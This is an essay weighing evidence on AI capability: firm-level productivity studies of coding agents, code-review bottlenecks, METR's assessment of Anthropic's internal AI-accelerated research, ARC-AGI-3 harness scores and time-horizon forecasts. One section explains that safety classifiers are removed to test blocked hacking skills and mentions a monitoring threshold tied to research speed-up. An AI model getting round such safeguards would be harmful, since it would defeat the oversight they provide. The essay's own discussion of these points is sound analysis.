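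Participants in the pilot couldn't withhold tasks, and none had to work without AI. The pilot measured whether a newer model helps people more than an older one. Because everyone used AI, it can't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. The result also comes from a single task that METR chose, speeding up a script, where improvement is unusually easy to measure. A developer who works on a large, old project with strict reviewers might gain much less from switching to Fable 5.

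## Records of AI use in companies

A programmer who finishes a script sooner doesn't necessarily help their employer release more software. Some sceptics therefore regard economic output as the most robust test of AI capability. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If AI could do much of the intellectual work that people do, companies would use it for that work.
2. They would then produce more, or employ fewer people.
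3. Neither has changed much.
4. So AI can't do much of that work.

DeBoer's wish to see AI change the world around him is a looser version of this. Output does have advantages over other evidence. Models can't memorize the answers in advance. Time lost to failed attempts and checking reduces the total, as it should. Measuring output also doesn't rely on programmers' impressions of their own speed, which were badly wrong in METR's trial.

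The software industry is the best place to try the test, because AI is furthest along there and the tools record most of what programmers do. A commit is a saved change to the code. A pull request is a larger change that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before they merge it into the product. A release is a version that users can get.

### More code, but not much more software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared the change in each firm's figures after it adopted AI tools with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair if the firms' figures would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which is plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilots delay adoption much longer at some firms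 than at others.

After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, but completed work hardly changed. Chen and Stratton measured completed work by counting closed items in Jira, a task-management program, where firms close an item once its code is in use. They also counted the larger items that cover a whole feature. Both counts rose slightly, by amounts that could be chance, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long an engineer would need for each item and found no sign that programmers were closing bigger ones.

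Firms could also have used the time saved to cut staff, in which case output would stay flat even though AI was doing a lot of the work. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after agents arrived. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers, so a moderate cut in engineers is still possible.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. In the May 2026 version of their paper, the tools' effect on activity shrinks at almost every step between typing code and releasing software. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted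 autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without these tools.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but this contrast may be slightly too strong, because the figure for releases may not include any effect from agents that work alone. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 20%, which together make about 30%. Without the agents that work alone, commits rose by 140%.

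Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any, and a growing share have almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need more time to attract users, but the data can't show which.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

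Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% rise at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which average over developers' early and later months with AI, gave about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods count some gains from AI as changes that would have happened over time anyway.

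Chen and Stratton's 23% is lower than 46% partly because it averages over everyone at a firm, including people who never use the tools. The company that He and colleagues studied also didn't limit developers' spending on AI, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry. They didn't measure what the extra code achieved, so the doubling doesn't show that developers produced twice as much useful software.

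### Bottlenecks

Suppose a team needs 100 hours to deliver a feature and spends 30 of them writing code. If AI makes the writing three times faster, it takes 10 hours and the whole feature takes 80. In general, if writing is a share $s$ of the job and becomes $k$ times faster, the job takes

$$1-s+\frac{s}{k}$$

of its former time, which here is $0.7+0.1=0.8$. The team can deliver 25% more features, although it writes code three times as fast. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, the other 70 hours would remain, and output could rise by at most 43%.

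If colleagues also spend ten more hours checking the AI's code, the feature takes 90 hours and the gain falls to 11%. Chen and Stratton's data couldn't have ruled out a gain of that size. So researchers might detect no change in what a firm completes even if its model writes code three times as fast as its programmers.

Work does seem to accumulate at the review stage. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Chen and Stratton found that the average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49% after firms adopted agents, from 7.03 days to 10.48. This is calendar time, including days when nobody looked at the request, so it doesn't mean that reviewers worked 49% more hours. But firms also moved people into reviewing code, and the proportion of employees who did it rose by 14%.

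Demirer and colleagues estimated how well extra output from AI can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two things are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The estimate was 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weight on AI's output $A$ and human effort $H$, total output is

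$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $A$ and $H$ both start at 1, tripling $A$ raises $Y$ by 24%, and increasing $A$ without limit raises $Y$ by only 26%. Once people are the bottleneck, a new model that only writes more code adds almost nothing to output, however much better it is at coding.

The economic argument is therefore weakest at its second step. Companies can use AI for a large share of their coding and still produce little more than before, so a small gain in output doesn't show that the model does its own part of the job badly. The size of the gain does matter to a company deciding whether to buy the tools, since the company pays for them whether the bottleneck is the model or the reviewers.

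### Work that needs checking

A sceptic can reply that the model's code is partly to blame for the bottleneck. Programmers are supposed to deliver code that their colleagues can accept. If a reviewer has to check a model's code at length and send it back, the model hasn't done the programmer's job, and its ability to write code is less useful than it seems.

The records give this reply some support. After firms adopted agents, comments per pull request rose by 35%. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the study, adds that the share of requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. A shortage of reviewers' time would make requests wait longer, but it wouldn't explain why they needed more correction. Length doesn't explain much either, since 30% more lines in 23% more requests is only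 about 6% more lines per request on average. The code seems to have been worse, although reviewers may also have read it with more suspicion.

Programmers describe the same burden. Half of the developers in a survey by Atlassian said they spent at least four hours a week managing AI's output, according to ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*. Four hours is a tenth of a 40-hour week, which would be enough to halve the saving in the example above. These are self-reports, and Atlassian sells software for organizing work, so it benefits if companies decide that their problem is disorganized work.

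But firms reviewed code before AI wrote any of it, so review alone doesn't show that a model can't program. Only the extra checking counts against the model, and companies partly choose how much checking to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, AI took part in reviewing only 10.8% of pull requests by March 2026.

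The company that relied more on AI reviewers doesn't seem to have suffered for it so far, since the share of code changes that its programmers later reversed didn't rise. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure would miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

Agents' work doesn't always take longer to merge than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects merged faster than people's in every month of the study, and that fewer of them got any review. The agents may have had easier changes to make, or project owners may have accepted the work without asking anyone else to review it.

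These results suggest that the agents of early 2026 could write a large amount of usable code, but that at many firms their code needed more correction than a colleague's.

### What the records miss

Companies often take years to benefit from a new technology. Research cited by He and colleagues shows that the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only when the firms also reorganized their work and taught people new skills. Coding agents have spread faster. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them only months after they appeared. But learning to use a tool well takes longer than installing it. In He and colleagues' study, three months after developers started using AI, their output was 1.51 times its earlier level, and after nine months it was 1.99 times. A study that ends soon after a firm adopts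 agents will therefore miss much of the gain. Still, anyone who attributes flat output to slow adoption should say by when they expect output to rise, and at which kind of firm.

Counts of completed work also leave out its cost. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. A company may leave a capable model unused because it costs more than the work is worth, and its records would look the same if the model couldn't do the work.

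The records also leave out jobs that nobody gave to AI. Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, suggests that many firms use AI for low-risk work such as fixing old bugs and keep it away from the features customers would notice most. If so, the firms' caution partly explains why the number of completed features stayed flat. The effect of AI also depends on where a company uses it. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output at the company they studied by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a rise that could be due to chance. The largest rise there, about 86%, was among managers. Many of them had probably written little code before, so some of this was work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

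Finally, the studies are published months after their data end. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and He and colleagues' data end in April, so neither study covers Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that 95% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had adopted agents by the end of it. That leaves few firms without agents for comparison, so their method will be harder to repeat for newer models.

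More recently, Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports 7.38 billion commits on GitHub in September 2026, and GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) describes the year's commits as a record. But commits were already rising much faster than releases when Demirer and colleagues did their study, so a record number of commits doesn't show that companies are finishing more software. Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to disappear if AI's code improves enough to need less human review. Reviewers should then leave fewer comments on each pull request and merge it sooner, and the same kind of records would show both changes.

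## Unreleased models, safeguards and test settings

Trials and company records mostly cover released models. In October 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models that scored better than any it had released. OpenAI was selling a version of GPT-6 Astra that refused advanced hacking requests. A month earlier, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems, published two scores for Astra on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. Someone who looked only at a released product, or at one score, could therefore underestimate what existing models can do.

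These cases concern present capabilities rather than future improvement, although most people can't check a claim that a company already has a better model.

### The models inside Anthropic

METR, which ran the trials of programmers, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. METR's researchers also did about 15 interviews with key staff.

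The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the unreleased models' codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and Model 4 in September or October. The public could read about Model 2 in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) but couldn't try it.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic includes some internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

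METR also drew on other evidence and judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi quotes this judgement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The released models don't show this change clearly. With those alone, thezvi concedes, you could argue that there was one jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, shows how much the estimated speedup depends on when the faster period began. Growth became 1.86 times as fast, rising from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, if that period began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with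 the next model, Opus 4.6. When METR added the newest unreleased models, the estimate rose only from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. The added models are useful mainly because they make it less likely that the jump was a single lucky one rather than the start of faster growth.

If progress has sped up, the delay before a release also matters more. A company that holds a model back for three months is about 4 points ahead of what the public can use if progress is 15.5 points a year, and about 7 points ahead if it is 28.8. A 7-point lead is nearly as large as the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Delays can also be longer than three months, as when OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven.

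### What a refusal shows

The public version of GPT-6 Astra will refuse a request to break into a computer network. The refusal isn't evidence that Astra lacks the skill, because OpenAI wants it to refuse whether or not it could do the job. If anything, the refusal is weak evidence of ability, since companies have more reason to block requests their models could carry out. But a company may also enjoy the publicity of having a model too dangerous to sell without restrictions.

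Anthropic's most advanced products clearly show the difference between a model and a product. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model in different configurations. Fable, the public version, has classifiers (programs that screen requests) that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos runs without some of these classifiers. If Fable turns down a request that Mythos carries out, the classifiers explain the difference. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, it first offered Mythos only to selected organizations, in April 2026, because of what the model could do.

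To find out whether a model has a skill that its maker blocks, testers have to remove the block. The programmer Simon Willison lists security test results in which Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, where Sol scored 30.3%. OpenAI presumably switched off refusals for these tests, since a model that refused to try would score very low.

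On a third test, which involved working out how finished programs function without seeing their original code, Astra succeeded 99.2% of the time within four attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 70%. So a score close to 100% doesn't mean Astra would be dependable on the first try.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then win, preferably in few moves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results in two harnesses.

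A game may take hundreds of moves, and the harness contacts the model many times along the way. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of them, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

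| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, the run without extra reasoning cost nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort and scored 27.5 points lower, perhaps because a model that has misunderstood a game keeps making useless moves.

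The 62.7% shows how Astra compares with other companies' models when all of them have the same simple software. The 99.9% shows how well Astra can play when it has the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. People made mistakes by mixing the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which Sol had scored in the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

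But TNW's headline exaggerates in the other direction. In the Standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, so the new model also made a very large difference.

The low scores of earlier models were partly a result of the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol, when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the stronger claim that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against a published 30.16%. Strands Agents is promoting that harness, so it would be good for ARC Prize to repeat the test. If the result holds up, the 30.16% score was accurate for the conditions of the test but far below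 the limit of Opus 5's ability.

The present-performance standard should probably favour the higher Astra score, since OpenAI built these features for its customers. But nobody wants an ARC-AGI-3 game solved for its own sake, and ARC Prize says the games have a narrow format with fixed rules and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Neither score measures how well Astra would do real work such as reviewing a lease.

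### Reasons for distrust

Anyone with the money and access can repeat the ARC-AGI-3 runs, at least on the public games, but METR's findings about Anthropic are much harder to check. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing material.

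Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. That is a reasonable excuse for secrecy, but readers still don't have the evidence.

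The missing pages also don't contain a proof. METR says in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best objection to the evidence that METR could publish. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez reports Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR hadn't relied mainly on the index and that the rest of its analysis was redacted. He may be right, but his reply can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR's reading of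 the redacted material.

The cause of the speed-up is even harder to check. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation, and it estimates, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number. What remains includes informal Slack polls in which employees using the latest internal model reported being up to 12 times as productive. METR rightly treated these polls as very weak evidence. The programmers in its own trial had thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

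The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, such as programming problems with a right answer, and METR lists this as one reason its estimate might be too high. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much less impressive results on messy work. He also complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as theirs. The index could also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that AI's progress on mathematics tests hasn't sped up much, even though models have begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Either way, a rate of 1.9 on the index doesn't mean that Claude is getting better at office work 1.9 times as fast.

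### Trusting the assessor

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but its *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR needs that access to do its work, so it has a reason not to offend them. Anthropic also invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress could be worth a great deal.

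METR shows some signs of independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported it. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR deeper access in August. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, so it doesn't seem to have set out to find one. The team also disclosed that its members disagreed.

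Anthropic also had a reason to want a low number. Rodriguez explains that the company had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said the speed-up was still less than a factor of two. METR later calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, which is too close to two to be confident from the data that Anthropic was below the threshold. Rodriguez says Anthropic has since acknowledged, in a filing for its share sale, that it has passed the threshold.

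### What later releases could show

METR's claim about the speed-up is falsifiable in Popper's sense, and a few people could check it today. Most of us can't, just as the public can't check a private company's accounts but an auditor can. It is fair to give such a claim less weight than a result anyone can reproduce, but not to treat it as unfalsifiable.

Later releases could provide some of that evidence. If Anthropic sells Model 4 next year and independent testers, using good prompts and a suitable harness, find it no better than the models on sale in October 2026, METR's account will look doubtful. For a fair test, Anthropic would have to say which released model is Model 4, and whether it has trained the model further or added safeguards that lower its scores.

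The rate of progress will take longer to check. If the old rate was 15.5 points a year on Anthropic's index, Ord's estimate of a 1.4-fold increase would make it about 22, and METR's estimate of 1.9 would make it about 29. After one year the two estimates would differ by only about 8 points, roughly the size of the Mythos jump. One impressive release therefore couldn't show which is right, but several models with known training dates might.

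That evidence may be slow to arrive. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, writes about the same announcement and says Anthropic will wait at least six weeks before it starts training its next model. If no new models come out for months, the scores of released models will stay flat however good the internal ones are, so flat scores wouldn't count against METR's estimate. Slower progress after the delay wouldn't either, because the estimate was for October.

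Even a full set of releases wouldn't show whether AI caused 80% of the speed-up, since better ideas or more staff could have produced the same models. Somebody has to see how the research was done. thezvi backs journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Less drastically, Anthropic could give a second group the access that METR had and let it reach its own estimate before the two groups compare results.

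## How forecasts of improvement and of limits have turned out

Outsiders may have to wait a long time to check how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026. But many older forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines, and how they turned out gives some idea of how much to trust the new ones.

A company that bases next year's plans on current AI performance is in effect forecasting no change. Anyone can compare the accuracy of that forecast with that of a forecast that the recent trend will continue.

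### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are poorly suited to comparing these forecasts over several years, because scores stop rising once the best models pass nearly every task. METR instead estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures task length by the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

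Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Professionals did most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. They ran each model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a pass or a fail.

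Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that can be written as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes people, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%.

The models METR tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, by the same curve, about 20% of five-hour tasks. It couldn't do everything a person can do in an hour, and it would fail half the time even on hour-long tasks like METR's.

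Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 post announcing the finding, METR said that if the trend lasted until the end of the decade, AI would be able to carry out month-long projects on its own. That date is still years away, but the trend also gave a forecast for models due out later in 2025.

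### The trend against no change

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and its time horizon was about 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, in late November. If horizons double every 207 days, Opus 4.5 should have had a horizon of

$$60\times 2^{273/207}\approx 150\text{ minutes}.$$

METR (2026) measured 320.

| Forecast for Opus 4.5 | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon ÷ prediction |
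|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 minutes | 5.3 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 150 minutes | 2.1 |

Both forecasts were too low, but the forecast of no change was much further off. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the interval, would have given a forecast of only about 190 minutes.

METR revised its tasks before publishing these figures, removing 15, adding 73 and changing 53 others. The increase was also about fivefold on the old set, where the two horizons were 56 and 289 minutes, so it doesn't appear to come from the new set favouring Opus 4.5.

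The wide confidence intervals are a bigger problem. They run from 32 to 106 minutes for Sonnet and from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. The intervals don't overlap, which is strong evidence against a forecast of no change. The trend forecast of 150 minutes is just below the interval for Opus 4.5, but it is extrapolated from Sonnet's uncertain figure, so this comparison is only weak evidence that progress was faster than the trend.

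The result also depends on the success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on the old tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. If Sonnet's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 56-minute horizon at 50%, it was between 9 and 14 minutes, and the trend would have predicted 23 to 35 minutes for Opus 4.5. So the trend was about right at 80% success but too low at 50%. Still, at 80%, predicting no change from a model only a few months older than Opus 4.5 might have been more accurate.

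Within months, METR's measurements could no longer show which of the two forecasts was more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The forecast of no change gave it a horizon of 5.3 hours, and the forecast based on the trend gave about 7. METR estimated 12 hours, but the journalist Timothy Lee points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes both predictions.

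### Objections to the time horizon

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. About a third of the groups of longer tasks that he could identify had public solutions, which models may have memorized. He is more worried about the people who provided the human times. METR got roughly three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew professionally. It paid them by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. Witkin mentions that METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, which makes the hourly pay less of a problem.

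If the people METR timed were slow, its time horizons are too long. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the software's maintainers did. A job that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

Witkin is right to distrust the absolute figures, but the growth rate is less sensitive to this problem. If all METR's testers had taken three times as long as they should have, the horizons for Sonnet and Opus 4.5 would both be three times too long, and Opus 4.5's would still be about five times Sonnet's. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between long and short tasks. That is possible, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thinks take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

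Witkin also considers the tasks unrealistic. The agent never has to work with other agents, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and little changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues had rated the tasks for this kind of "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks that should have been the main result. It is certainly more relevant to someone who wants to replace a programmer. But Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving on the messier half about as fast as on the other half, so the low success rate doesn't support a forecast of no change.

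In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call the time horizon arbitrary. The time people take to count words, for example, depends on the length of the passage. Marcus and Davis say you could probably collect one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks on which GPT-4 had a horizon of 30 seconds, and another on which it had one of 20 minutes. METR's revision partly supports them, since changing the tasks cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

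Their conclusion that nobody can meaningfully use the graph to make predictions goes too far. A time horizon means little without the list of tasks behind it, but an increase on a fixed list still shows that models have improved. Human time also isn't an arbitrary measure of difficulty for METR's tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that the time a task takes humans predicts quite well overall how hard it is for AI, although the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

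Marcus and Davis have a stronger argument when they say that software may be unlike other work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats METR's clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real, but points out that a computer could score every one of METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. Models may improve more slowly at work that computers can't score.

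METR's results for Claude Mythos caused alarm online in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph based on it doesn't measure reliability at all. The 50% figure leaves out, for example, that Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes. Most businesses would want a success rate well above 80%, but Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95% with any confidence.

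### Harder tasks and real research

METR can measure a model's limit only if it has tasks both below and above that limit. By early 2026, its longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the model's estimated horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR also warns on its page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

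*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next results on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

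Trends are hard to find in results like these. A person has to judge each attempt, and if no model so far has produced a useful test, there is no growth rate to extrapolate. The next model might produce none or several.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real internal research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
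|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A forecast of no change would have done badly here too. Agents had a higher success rate on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At those fairly low success rates, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

Reliability improved much less. Fitting METR's curve to the four figures, using the middle length of each group of tasks, gives a 50% horizon that grew from a little under an hour to a little over two hours, and an 80% horizon that grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, especially the 80% ones, which extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table.

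Naam used more detailed data and also got a time horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success, after allowing for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google was 9 minutes. Extrapolations based on METR's benchmark gave horizons 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. Part of the difference may be that researchers know their own work well and so finish a task faster than METR's testers would. Naam thinks that could account for a factor of 10 at most.

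### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Overconfident forecasts about AI are much older than LLMs. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting in the 1970s that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about analysing images and was wrong about the timing. Even if he had been right about images, the advice wouldn't have followed, because radiologists also do work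 such as carrying out procedures and advising other doctors.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. By September 2025, AI wasn't writing 90% of code across the software industry. Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant, and he later said the forecast had come true at Anthropic, so people could reasonably disagree about whether he was right.

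The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job AI can do. Demirer and colleagues estimate that, among developers who adopted every kind of AI tool, roughly 94% of the lines of code wouldn't have existed without AI, but releases rose by only 30%.

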